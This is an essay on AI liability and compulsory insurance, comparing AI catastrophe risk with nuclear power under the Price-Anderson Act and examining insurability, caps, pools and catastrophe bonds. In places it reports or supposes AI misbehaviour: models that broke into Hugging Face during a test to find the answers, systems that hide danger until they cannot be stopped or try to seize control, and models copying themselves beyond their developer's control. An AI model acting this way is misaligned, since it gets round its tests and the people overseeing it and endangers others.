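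A developer could also try to keep accidents out of court. If it faced an $80 billion award, it would have good reason to offer an injured person many times the value of the injury to settle confidentially. The payment would still deter the developer somewhat, but the public and other developers might never learn of the warning. Ramakrishnan points to another way to avoid liability, which is to publish the model. If a criminal attacks someone with a model that anyone can download, the victim may be unable to prove which model it was, whereas a developer that runs a model on its own computers can keep records of its use. The threat of liability may therefore encourage a developer to publish a model when that is the more dangerous choice, and Weil's punitive damages would strengthen that incentive. A legislature could go beyond tort law and reduce the incentive with regulation that requires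 developers to report accidents and keep records.

Some catastrophes might come without any earlier accident. A terrorist might need a model's help only once to make a virus, and a capable enough system might behave well until it could no longer be stopped. Weil replies that his rule can work without any near misses, as long as developers expect that a dangerous system would probably cause one first. A system might try to take control too early and fail, for example after defrauding people to raise money. It might also have only a narrow goal, like the system running the clinical trial, and not try to avoid getting caught. The July break-in suggests that some systems reveal dangerous behavior before they cause a disaster, but it can't show how many would.

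Weil concedes that lawmakers will need other tools where developers can be confident that no such warning will occur. He proposes that lawmakers require developers to carry more liability insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities, so that a developer would start paying for the risk at deployment, even if no accident followed.

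## Compulsory insurance and capped liability: nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

Since 1957, the Price-Anderson Act has required anyone who runs a commercial reactor in the United States to carry liability insurance against a catastrophe. In exchange, the Act limits what the whole industry can owe for one accident. Weil would also require AI developers to carry insurance, but he would add huge punitive damages for the risks that no insurer could cover. Price-Anderson does nearly the opposite by capping liability and, in at least some cases, forbidding punitive damages.

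### Why insurers would not cover reactors

The federal government had a monopoly on nuclear power until 1954, when Congress let private companies build and run reactors under license. Few companies were eager to do so. In 1957, a study by the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated the industry, estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion in property damage, but insurers were willing to cover only $60 million.

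Insurers had good reasons to limit the coverage they offered for reactors. An insurer normally covers thousands of similar risks, so many premiums pay for a few losses and the insurer can use past claims to set its prices. Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Price-Anderson Act*, a draft report to Congress for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, that there were few reactors, that they would bring in little premium income, and that nobody could reliably predict how often one would fail. Power companies and their suppliers told Congress that they would not enter the business unless it limited their liability.

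The 1957 Act limited liability to $560 million per accident. Reactor owners had to buy $60 million of liability insurance, the most the private market would sell, and the government promised the other $500 million. If the worst accident in the 1957 study had happened, the victims would have received about 8 percent of the value of their lost property and nothing for the deaths.

The Act also directs claims to the reactor's operator. The operator's insurance covers everyone who might be legally liable, including the companies that designed the plant or supplied its parts, so a victim doesn't need to work out which of them was at fault. Under a 1966 amendment, defendants lose most of their usual defenses after a serious enough accident. A claimant then has to prove the injury or property damage, the amount of the loss, and that radioactive material from the plant caused it, but not that anyone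 was careless.

In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's money with the industry's. The owner of each large reactor had to promise up to $5 million toward the cost of an accident at any other large reactor, payable only after the accident. When the 80th large reactor got its license in November 1982, these promises totaled $400 million. Private insurance had reached $160 million by then, so the two covered the whole $560 million and the government no longer had to contribute.

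### Who would pay today

The cap has risen a great deal since then. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives these figures for 2025:

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | Insurers, out of yearly premiums | $500 million per site |
| Industry pool | Owners of the 95 participating reactors, after an accident | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion |
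| Surcharge | The same owners, if a court finds that the first two layers may fall short | Up to about $7.9 million per reactor, or $750 million |

The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the total compensation available under the Price-Anderson Act at about $16.3 billion per accident. Beyond that, victims depend on Congress, which has committed to consider further relief but not to pay any particular amount. Their own insurance would not cover them, because American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents. In 2024 Congress extended the Act to the end of 2065.

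A severe accident could cost more than this total. Arceneaux and colleagues collected reactor owners' own estimates of the worst accident at their plants, and the costs outside the plant ranged from about $6 billion to $57 billion. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan did more than $200 billion in damage, of which today's total would cover about 8 percent.

The industry pool also depends on companies paying for a disaster they did not cause. The Act spreads their payments over several years and limits how much they pay each year, to about $20 million per reactor in 2021. Arceneaux and colleagues found that some of the smaller companies and those with several reactors might be unable to pay more than $50 million a year.

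### Three Mile Island

The Act has had one serious test, the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. When the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area, insurance adjusters were already there to advance money for their living expenses. The adjusters asked people to return any unspent money, and some families sent back several thousand dollars in total. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action by residents for their economic losses.

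The last lawsuit ended in 2003. By then the insurers had paid about $71 million, with $42 million going to claimants and $29 million to expenses such as legal costs. That was about half of the $140 million in private cover available at the time, so the owners of other reactors paid nothing. No American accident has drawn on the industry pool, which now makes up more than 90 percent of the available cover.

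Arceneaux and colleagues credit the Act with protecting the public at negligible cost to taxpayers. That is true so far, but mainly because no American reactor has had an accident like Fukushima. Insurers quickly paid a modest number of claims after Three Mile Island, but that is little evidence of whether the system could handle a disaster that cost hundreds of times as much.

### Heated lakes and a hypothetical accident

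The cap had already survived a court challenge. Duke Power was building two nuclear plants in the 1970s, McGuire in North Carolina and Catawba in South Carolina. An environmental group, a labor union and 40 people who lived nearby sued the company and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They argued that the cap was unconstitutional because it would deprive them of full compensation after a major reactor accident. The trial judge held four days of hearings, largely on whether the plaintiffs could sue before any accident had happened, and ruled in their favor in *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission*.

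The Supreme Court reversed that decision but agreed that the neighbors had standing. According to the summary of *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc.* (1978), the plants would warm two nearby lakes and release small amounts of radiation in normal operation, and these effects were immediate enough to count as an injury in fact. Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for six justices, therefore did not have to decide whether the chance of an accident, or the fear of one, would have been enough for standing.

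It was harder to connect the warming of the lakes to the liability cap. The trial judge had found it substantially likely that Duke would be unable to finish and run the plants without the Act, relying mostly on what the industry had told Congress in the 1950s and again in 1975. Without the cap, the plants would probably not operate and the lakes would stay cool, so a ruling for the neighbors would remedy their injury. Duke's side objected that warm water had nothing to do with the right to compensation after an accident. Burger replied that only taxpayer suits require such a connection between the injury and the legal claim.

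Justice Potter Stewart thought the Supreme Court should have ordered the case dismissed. No such accident had ever happened, and he called it "sheer speculation" that one ever would. He wrote that an interest in a lake's temperature should not allow someone to challenge a limit on liability for an unrelated disaster. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Supreme Court Jumps Standing Hurdles to Uphold Price-Anderson Act* (1978) made a similar criticism in its title. Stewart was right that the injury was a pretext, since lake temperature was not the neighbors' main worry. But dismissal would have left the cap unreviewed until after a disaster, when victims would already be relying on it.

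The neighbors then lost on the merits. The trial judge had found the cap irrational because it bore no relation to the possible losses, encouraged carelessness and gave victims nothing in return. Burger answered each point:

- **The amount.** Any figure would be somewhat arbitrary. An accident costing more than $560 million was extremely unlikely, and Congress had promised to "take whatever action is deemed necessary and appropriate" if one happened.
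- **Carelessness.** The cap did not weaken the licensing process, in which officials reviewed each plant's safety. In an accident the utility itself would also probably suffer the largest loss.
- **A fair exchange.** Victims gave up an uncertain claim against a company that might soon run out of money, and got a surer claim on a $560 million fund without having to prove fault.

The accident at Three Mile Island soon supported Burger's point about the utility's own losses. Cleaning up the damaged reactor cost about $973 million, nearly 14 times what the insurers paid for claims by the public.

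### Neighbors of a data center

People who live near a data center may also have present injuries, such as noise from cooling fans all night, exhaust from gas turbines or a shrinking water supply. Could they use those injuries under *Duke Power* to get a court to consider whether the models inside might cause a catastrophe?

Residents would have their best chance of getting standing if Congress capped AI developers' liability. They could then claim that the cap had made the data center possible, as the Carolina neighbors did with the reactors. But companies have built data centers without a cap, so it would be hard to show that this one depended on it. Even with standing, the residents would have to overcome Burger's ruling that Congress may limit liability to encourage an industry.

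Without a liability cap to challenge, the residents would have to sue the developer, and *Duke Power* would help them less. A court order against training a dangerous model would not necessarily quiet the fans, because the owner could use the same computers for something else. The noise might give the residents standing and even a good nuisance claim, but the usual remedy would be to reduce the noise. It would not supply the injury that a negligence claim over extinction still lacks. In the reactor case, the warm water and the feared accident came from the same plant. An AI catastrophe might start with a copy of the model running a thousand miles away, and the people next to the data center would be in no more danger than anyone else.

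### Trout's plan for AI

Cristian Trout, a researcher on AI insurance, wants lawmakers to copy much of the nuclear system. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes special rules for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law might define these events by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the threat involved (such as a biological weapon), or the target (such as a power grid). Ordinary tort law would still govern everything else.

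For these events, liability would be strict, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. It would also be exclusive, so only the developer would be liable, not, for example, a company that had built an app on its model. Insurers would not have to cover the same disaster under several companies' policies, which would leave them more money to insure the developer. Liability would be capped, and compulsory insurance would ensure that some of the money to pay victims was available.

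Trout supports capping liability even for a company that already pays too little, because bankruptcy limits its liability anyway. If the legal cap is well above what the company could pay, and the company must also carry insurance, victims are better off than under unlimited liability they can't collect on. He adds that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap. He doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, rather than just making them do less.

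The size of the cap matters. In the earlier example, a developer worth $500 billion faced a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, so its expected liability was $50 million a year. A $200 billion cap would cut that to $20 million. Trout wants the cap to be well above what the company could pay, which in this example would mean more than $500 billion. But the developer's market value would probably collapse after a disaster, and victims might never be able to collect anything like that much, so a legislature would have to estimate the remaining value before setting the cap.

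The same comparison affects whether a cap would be constitutional. Burger thought $560 million was a fair exchange for a claim against a utility that might run out of money. A fund of $16 billion would be a much worse exchange for victims who could otherwise sue a company with $100 billion left.

Compulsory insurance has a clearer advantage when a developer underestimates the danger. Such a developer has little reason to fear liability, but it would still have to pay a premium based on the insurer's estimate. It would also bear this cost every year, before any harm occurs, instead of in a distant lawsuit that its managers do not expect.

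Trout says that insurance cannot fully replace regulation. His plan also covers only disasters that somebody could pay for. For larger ones, he suggests that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers for the risk. Even with government insurance, no one would be left to collect after human extinction.

### When insurers make companies safer

Insurance can also make people less careful because someone else will pay for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examines when insurers reduce accidents enough to outweigh this effect. Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance firm, which did not fund the article.

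Insurers have sometimes acted like regulators. Car insurers developed crash tests before the government did and lobbied to make airbags mandatory. But insurers can also save money by helping a client avoid liability without making anyone safer. Trout cites research by the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity policy professor Josephine Wolff, who found that some cyber insurers helped companies hire lawyers who kept damaging findings hidden. He therefore favors clear, strict liability, under which hiding evidence of carelessness would benefit the insurer less.

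He thinks insurers do the most good when they cover a few large clients against rare but enormous losses. They cannot wait for such losses before adjusting their prices, so they have to study the danger in advance. He thinks it also helps to have one specialized insurer cover the whole industry, because it can fund safety research without competitors copying the results. He considers a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, the best option because the customers keep what they save by preventing accidents.

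A badly designed mandate would do little of this. If the law required thousands of AI businesses to carry $100 million in cover for all kinds of harm, insurers would exclude catastrophes wherever they could and spend little effort on each client. The largest developers would use captives, which are insurance subsidiaries that cover only their parent company. A captive would rarely refuse its parent anything.

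Trout would apply the mandate only to the few developers at the frontier and only to named catastrophes. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion in cover from a highly rated insurer, and a captive insurer would not count. From talking to insurers, he expects that no single one would offer much more than $500 million. He wants the government to encourage the developers to form a mutual, and to threaten to make the insurance industry set up a joint pool if the developers do not. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, also proposes a mutual, which would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and fund shared research.

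The nuclear law's rule for how much insurance to require would be a poor model for AI. According to American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that writes the reactor policies, the Act sets the required amount at the most that private insurers will sell. Insurers are now pulling back from AI (Allen, 2026, *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*), so the same rule might require a frontier developer to carry very little coverage. Trout's fixed minimum avoids this problem.

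### Can insurers price the danger?

Trout's best evidence that insurers can judge the risk of a rare catastrophe comes from nuclear power. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers assumed about one serious accident in every 400 years of reactor operation. A 1975 government report had estimated one in every 20,000 years. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewed the accident record in 1992, the insurers' figure proved closer to it. The comparison is a little unfair to the government, since its estimate came before Three Mile Island and the study of premiums came after. Premiums also include an extra charge for uncertainty, so a high premium does not prove that the insurer estimated the risk accurately.

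Insurers have done worse with dangers they had not thought of. Before September 11, 2001, they usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge, and the attacks then cost them $32.5 billion. Trout concludes that they need a regular process for imagining new disasters. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes that the government organize this process. The government has long required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter wants the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

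People have now imagined AI catastrophes, but insurers would still be guessing at the odds. Trout expects them to charge 6 to 10 percent of the amount insured for policies of up to a few hundred million dollars. The average premium for a nuclear site is $1.5 million for $500 million in cover, or 0.3 percent, so the AI rate would be at least 20 times as high. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers could tell a careful AI company from a careless one. Trout partly agrees, but replies that insurers could still charge more for larger operations and refuse to cover a developer that skipped a basic precaution. Premiums based on size would discourage developers from doing too much, but wouldn't reward them for doing it safely.

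Shavell's judgment-proof problem applies to insurers as well as firms. Even an insurer that knew the odds exactly would have a reason to ignore the worst cases, because it can lose only the amount of the policy. Suppose it has written $2 billion in cover for the developer in the example. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster costs the insurer only $200,000 a year on average, so it would gain almost nothing by insisting on the $200 million precaution that removes the risk. If the precaution also prevented a 1 in 100 chance of a $2 billion accident, the insurer would save another $20 million, which is still far less than the precaution costs.

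Trout's partial answer is that insurers fear bankruptcy, and so take more care over a loss that could ruin them than its expected cost would justify. A mutual with $2 billion might well insist on precautions that a larger insurer would not. But it would do so to avoid losing $2 billion, and would have no greater financial reason to prevent a loss 5,000 times as large.

### What the cap gives away

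A cap can amount to a subsidy. If an accident costs more than the limit, the victims or the taxpayers bear the rest, so the company can sell its product for less than if it had to pay for that risk. The trial judge in the Duke case objected that people near the plants would bear this cost while society as a whole got the electricity. Burger thought the aim of encouraging nuclear power justified the difference.

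The size of the subsidy depends on how much the company could have paid without a cap. A small utility with one reactor would go bankrupt long before paying $16 billion, so the cap saves it little, and victims can collect far more from the industry pool than they could have from the utility. A rich AI developer would save much more. Congress also adopted the nuclear cap because companies refused to build reactors without one, whereas AI developers are already racing one another without a cap. The reason for a subsidy is therefore weaker for AI, though that could change. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety and expects conflict over who will pay. Developers that face larger bills will have more reason to ask Congress for a limit.

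The physical differences between reactors and AI models are harder to overcome. A reactor stays in one place and holds a known quantity of fuel. Its accidents can be very large, as Fukushima was, but they spread from a single site, and officials can evacuate the area and measure the radiation. A model can run in thousands of places at once, and every copy may have the same flaw. A disaster could therefore injure people in many countries at the same time, with no natural limit on the damage.

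This would also make a shared pool less reliable. The nuclear pool works in theory because 95 reactors are unlikely to fail together, so the owners of the other 94 can pay for one accident. Five AI developers could raise $15 billion by contributing $3 billion each, an amount the largest could probably afford. A $200 billion pool would require $40 billion from each, perhaps just after the same disaster had wrecked the market for all of them.

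*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) expects disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" and how much cover to require for incidents of different severity. Suppose a criminal uses a model to help disable a hospital network. The developer would say that this was an ordinary crime to which the special rules did not apply, while the company that sold the hospital its software would want them to apply, so that only the developer could be liable.

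### What the insurers did and what the regulator did

Insurers were only one part of the nuclear safety system that supporters of AI insurance often cite as a success. They paid the claims after Three Mile Island. American Nuclear Insurers also employs nuclear engineers to inspect plants, and it charges higher premiums for plants they rate as less safe. Trout notes that these ratings agree fairly well with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reports. This agreement is good evidence that insurers can recognize a dangerous plant, but weaker evidence that they made plants safer, because the regulator also inspected them and could have caused the improvements.

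The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has powers that no insurer has. A company needs its license to build or run a reactor, and the commission can order changes at every plant in the country, as it did after the 2001 attacks and after Fukushima. It also filled a gap in Price-Anderson, which covers harm to the public but not the cost of cleaning up the reactor itself. After Three Mile Island, the commission began requiring separate insurance for that cost, now at least $1.06 billion per site.

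The industry also monitors itself through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which reactor owners set up after the accident to inspect plants and share good practice. Each owner has a reason to support it because one company's accident could cost the others money and turn the public against nuclear power. Trout describes a utility that ignored the institute's warnings. The institute passed them to the utility's board and to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. The institute's influence therefore depended partly on being able to report problems to a regulator.

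Trout acknowledges the risk that private regulation of AI might leave the government without the staff and knowledge to regulate it. He notes that insurers sometimes try out a safety rule that lawmakers later adopt, as with airbags. In nuclear power, however, licensing came first. Congress required it in 1954 and added insurance three years later. Burger relied on licensing in 1978 when he rejected the argument that the cap would make companies careless. His other reason was that an accident would hurt the utility most, which is also less true of AI. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they entered computers that OpenAI didn't own. If Congress capped AI developers' liability without licensing their models, developers would have less reason to be careful, and no official would yet have the power to stop them.

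## Will insurers cover an AI catastrophe? Anthropic's disclosure and the insurance market

A law requiring AI developers to buy insurance works only if insurers will sell it. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that perhaps no insurer could cover the worst cases. The warning appeared in the second amendment to its registration statement, the document a company must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission before it offers shares to the public.

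Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other groups suing in San Francisco quote Anthropic on "the scale of harm that could result from a catastrophic AI-related incident". They paraphrase Anthropic as saying that the harm might be too great for the entire insurance industry combined to underwrite. Anthropic gave a similar warning in its original filing of October 26, writing that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). It also wrote that its own policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (2026) quotes a broader warning of "catastrophic or existential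 risks to humanity".

Companies tend to list every possible danger in an IPO filing, because investors can sue over a serious risk that the company left out. The word "may" also commits Anthropic to very little. But some of its other disclosures concern obligations it already has. Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that insurance did not fully cover the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors. Anthropic had also promised to cover some other parties' losses without an upper limit. A catastrophe could exceed the company's insurance too, since a dispute over books already has.

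### What makes a risk insurable

Insurers want many customers whose losses are independent, odds they can estimate, and a limit on the possible loss. An AI catastrophe meets none of these conditions well.

Suppose an insurer covers a thousand businesses, each with a 1 percent chance a year of losing $10 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or $100 million, and there is less than a 0.2 percent chance that it will owe more than $200 million. Now suppose all thousand businesses depend on one AI model, and each year there is a 1 percent chance that a flaw in it costs every business $10 million at once. The insurer's average loss is still $100 million a year, but it owes nothing in most years and $10 billion about once a century.

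The insurer would need about $10 billion in reserve, instead of $200 million, to be sure it could pay. If investors want an extra 5 percent a year for tying up that money, the reserve costs $500 million a year instead of $10 million. Each customer's premium then rises from about $110,000 to about $600,000, although the customer's expected loss has not changed. Selling more policies normally makes an insurer's results steadier, but here it would only increase the amount the insurer owes after a disaster.

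According to Allen, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers could not afford a mistake by one AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". Something similar happened in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. *Machine State of Mind*, a report by CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, warns that AI is already creating this kind of accumulated exposure.

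Insuring the AI developers themselves is a different problem because there are too few of them for an insurer to average out its losses, as was the case with the first nuclear reactors.

The odds are also hard to estimate. LawAI, a legal research group, explains that insurers struggled to model cyberattacks because organizations rarely had to report them and kept quiet for fear of lawsuits. Data on AI losses is only beginning to accumulate. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits. Such data may help an insurer price a policy against deepfakes, but it is almost no help in estimating the chance that a model will help someone start a pandemic. Even ordinary losses vary widely. Allen lists both the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada owed because of its chatbot's mistake and Anthropic's $1.5 billion.

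Better data would help insurers, and Allen wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to collect it. Companies would report routine incidents voluntarily and anonymously, as pilots report near misses, while a statute would require them to report severe ones. The statute could also keep the reports out of lawsuits. That would encourage honesty, but it could weaken tort law by depriving plaintiffs of the evidence they need to prove carelessness.

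The third condition is a limit on the loss. An insurer can always limit its own loss by capping the policy, but this condition is met only if a cap it could afford would cover much of the harm. Losses from cyberattacks are limited because companies can reverse most of the damage, for example by restoring files from a backup, whereas nobody could reverse the deaths from an engineered virus. Actuarial Review, a magazine for actuaries, who calculate insurance risks, suggests that even the harm from a language model's false statements may be harder to limit than cyberattack losses, since a developer can block a false statement about someone without being able to erase it from its data.

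American property and casualty insurers had a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion at the end of 2024, and they need it to back the policies they have already sold on homes, cars and businesses. Anthropic's warning holds for a $10 trillion disaster, because the loss would be about nine times that surplus and insurers could not cover it. They have enough money to cover a $20 billion disaster but may not want to.

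The insurers' own standard test supports their caution. In 1982 the actuary Baruch Berliner published nine criteria for deciding whether a risk is insurable, and in October 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, applied them to generative AI. According to Allen, it found that AI failed three outright, including the maximum possible loss and the insurer's ability to know what its customer is doing, and that five more were difficult to meet. That assessment covered ordinary business uses of AI, which are much easier to insure than a catastrophe.

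### Exclusions, small policies and thin cover

Most business policies do not mention AI, so people generally assume they cover it. Insurers call this silent cover and have begun to remove it. W.R. Berkley, a large American insurer, proposed wording that would exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a defendant could lose its cover because a plaintiff mentioned AI in a complaint, even if AI had nothing to do with the injury.

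The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced an exclusion for generative AI that took effect on January 1, 2026. More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions that year. In April, *The Information* reported that state regulators had approved over 80 percent of the requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. Allen notes that approval allows insurers to exclude AI but doesn't require them to, and that AIG said it had no current plans to do so. In July the office confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents, eleven days before OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

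Even if a business keeps its silent cover, that cover may not apply. Under some cyber policies, coverage depends on what a "user" did. If the policy defines a user as an employee or a contractor, it may not cover damage by a rogue AI agent. A ruling against Meta shows how uncertain old policies can be. In February 2026, a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of the company's insurers did not have to defend it against thousands of claims over social media addiction.

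A few insurers sell policies written for AI. Munich Re pays if a customer's system falls below an agreed level of accuracy. Armilla covers hallucinations, poor performance and regulatory violations, up to $25 million per customer. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, offers up to $50 million, but only for systems that have passed tests against its safety standard. These policies suit a company whose chatbot gives customers bad advice, but their limits are far too low to cover a catastrophe.

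The leading developers have somewhat more cover. By October 2025, OpenAI had bought up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks, according to the *Financial Times*. That would pay for at most 3 percent of a $10 billion disaster. Semafor compared the developers' difficulty getting insured with the early cyber insurance market, in which insurers suffered heavy losses before they raised premiums and narrowed their cover.

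Developers also protect themselves by contract. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. The clause binds only customers who agreed to it, so a stranger injured in a catastrophe could still sue for the full loss. But the limit could leave a business with most of the cost of a model's failure just as its own insurer excludes AI.

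The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think fears about AI's insurability will prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". They point out that existing policies pay some AI claims, and they expect a separate market to develop, as one did for cyberattacks. They may well be right about ordinary claims. But cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and its growth is weak evidence about whether anyone will insure against a disaster larger than the industry's surplus.

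### Who would have to insure, and for how much

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has called on governments to make AI companies carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. Trout and Weil would focus such a requirement on the most dangerous systems, so in practice it would fall on frontier developers.

When the duty to insure begins matters as much as who bears it. During an internal test of their hacking ability, with their safeguards switched off, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. A law that required insurance only at public release would not have applied. A better law would require developers to have cover before they test a dangerous model or use it internally, and perhaps before they finish training it.

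The cover would also have to last as long as the danger. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can switch the model off if its insurance policy lapses. But if a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, copies will remain in use for years, so lawmakers would have to make the developer pay in advance for cover that continues after publication.

As for the amount, a July 2026 report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and others, including researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, sketched about $500 million of private cover per company and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. Weil's idea of raising the requirement with a model's dangerous capabilities would need a schedule. An invented one might look like this:

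| What tests show the model can do | Required cover |
|---|---|
| Gives an amateur little help with weapons or hacking | $500 million |
| Helps a trained biologist make a dangerous virus, or breaks into well-defended networks | $5 billion |
| Guides an amateur through making the virus, or copies itself to computers its developer does not control | $50 billion |

If insurers charged the 6 to 10 percent that Trout expects for much smaller policies, a developer would pay $300 million to $500 million a year at the second level and $3 billion to $5 billion at the third. The schedule is meant to let developers save billions by making their models less dangerous. But a developer could save the same amount by getting a dangerous model to score slightly below the threshold, so it shouldn't run the tests that decide its own premium.

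An insurer could run them, since it would lose money if it underestimated the danger. But insurers have little expertise and often little access to the models, as developers now restrict some of their most capable ones to selected customers. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers were left to "price uncertainty rather than risk". A government laboratory could demand access, but its staff would lose nothing if they were wrong.

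Allen prefers private verifiers licensed by the state, an idea developed by Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored his research. Connecticut enacted a version in June 2026. From July 2027, the state can license up to five organizations to check AI systems against safety goals it sets. Participation is voluntary, and a developer that passes can use the result as evidence in court. An Ohio bill would go further by presuming that a verified developer is not liable for the kind of harm the verifier checked for. Such a presumption would be hard to combine with compulsory insurance, because an insurer pays only what its customer legally owes. If verification makes the developer harder to sue, victims may get nothing from the policy.

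Connecticut's law and Ohio's bill reward verification but do not require developers to buy insurance. California comes closer with driverless cars, since a company testing them on public roads must have $5 million in insurance, a bond for the same amount, or proof that it could pay the sum itself. In 2020, the European Parliament asked for compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI, with compensation capped at €2 million for deaths and injuries, but the European Commission left the insurance requirement out of the liability law it proposed in 2022. Either amount would cover only a small part of the losses from a catastrophe.

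California's third option shows a problem with applying a mandate to rich companies. If a developer could comply by proving that it had $50 billion, victims would have some assurance of payment, but no outsider would need to examine the model. Lawmakers who want an independent assessment would have to require outside insurance for at least part of the amount.

Legislators would also have to decide what happens if nobody will sell the cover. In 2012 the United States and its allies cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports require that insurance, so the tankers could not unload there, and Iran's exports fell sharply. Requiring $50 billion in cover for the most dangerous AI models would amount to banning them if insurers offered only $500 million. People who fear those models might welcome a ban, but the legislature would have imposed it without saying so,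 and it would end whenever an insurer became optimistic or reckless enough to sell the cover.

### Paying for losses above the private limit

Avoiding an accidental ban requires another source of money for the top layer. A mutual pool like the one reactor owners fund is one option, but the same disaster might ruin several members just when they had to pay into the pool.

Catastrophe bonds avoid that weakness by raising the money beforehand. Investors buy the bonds, and a trust holds their money. The investors earn interest well above the normal rate, but if a specified disaster happens, the trust uses some or all of their money to pay claims. Investors would demand more interest if they thought the danger was greater, so the rate would also indicate how great they thought it was.

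Investors like catastrophe bonds partly because hurricanes have little to do with the stock market. An AI disaster would probably also cause AI shares to crash, so investors might demand a very high return on bonds that cover one. The whole catastrophe bond market was worth more than $50 billion in 2025, mostly for storms and earthquakes, and bonds for AI disasters could attract only a fraction of that.

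The contract must also define the disaster precisely. In 2017 the World Bank sold pandemic bonds to help poor countries, but the conditions for payment included a 12-week wait after an outbreak began. Covid-19 didn't meet all the conditions until April 2020, after the virus had spread around the world. The bonds and related contracts paid out about $196 million. An AI bond would need to specify, for example, whether a model "causes" an attack that a criminal plans with its help.

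A government can cover far larger losses than investors will. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, the US Treasury shares the cost of an attack if the Treasury secretary certifies it as terrorism and the industry's insured losses exceed $200 million. Each insurer first bears losses equal to 20 percent of its yearly premiums in the relevant lines of business, and the government then pays 80 percent of the rest. An insurer with $5 billion in those premiums and $3 billion in losses would bear the first $1 billion plus a fifth of the remaining $2 billion, or $1.4 billion, and the Treasury would pay the other $1.6 billion. The program stops paying when losses reach $100 billion in a year.

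The federal Terrorism Risk Insurance Program can cover a cyberattack that the Treasury secretary certifies as terrorism, which might include one carried out with AI, but not an accident caused by a model that escaped its developer's control. Congress would need to pass a new law to cover such accidents and clearly define which ones qualify. After a cyberattack in 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers argued for years over whether a war exclusion applied to $1.4 billion in losses, and settled only in January 2024.

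The terrorism program also charges insurers nothing in advance. The July 2026 industry report warned that this acts as a subsidy and cited evidence that it makes people less careful. Its 37 authors broadly favor government involvement, which makes their warning somewhat more credible. Allen therefore recommends the nuclear model, in which the developer's own insurance pays first, then the industry's pool, then the government. An AI developer has more control over its models than an office owner has over terrorists, so free public cover would do more to weaken the developer's incentive to be careful. Charging developers for the cover, as Trout suggests, would reduce this problem, but officials would then have to estimate odds that private insurers could not.

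### Cover that no one could claim

All these arrangements pay survivors. An insurer would never receive a claim for human extinction, so it has no financial reason to charge for the risk. Investors in a catastrophe bond would not demand extra interest for that risk either, because they would not be alive to use the money.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that uses up a $5 billion policy, and a separate 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction. The insurer's expected claims are $5 million a year, all from the first risk. A precaution that halved only the chance of extinction would not lower the premium, although it would save four million lives a year on average in a population of 8 billion.

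Supporters of a mandate can reply that its main value would come before any claim, because a developer could not deploy a model until an outsider had examined it and agreed to take on some of the risk. Anthropic told investors that delaying a model for more testing could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes. A requirement that applied to every developer would reduce that disadvantage.

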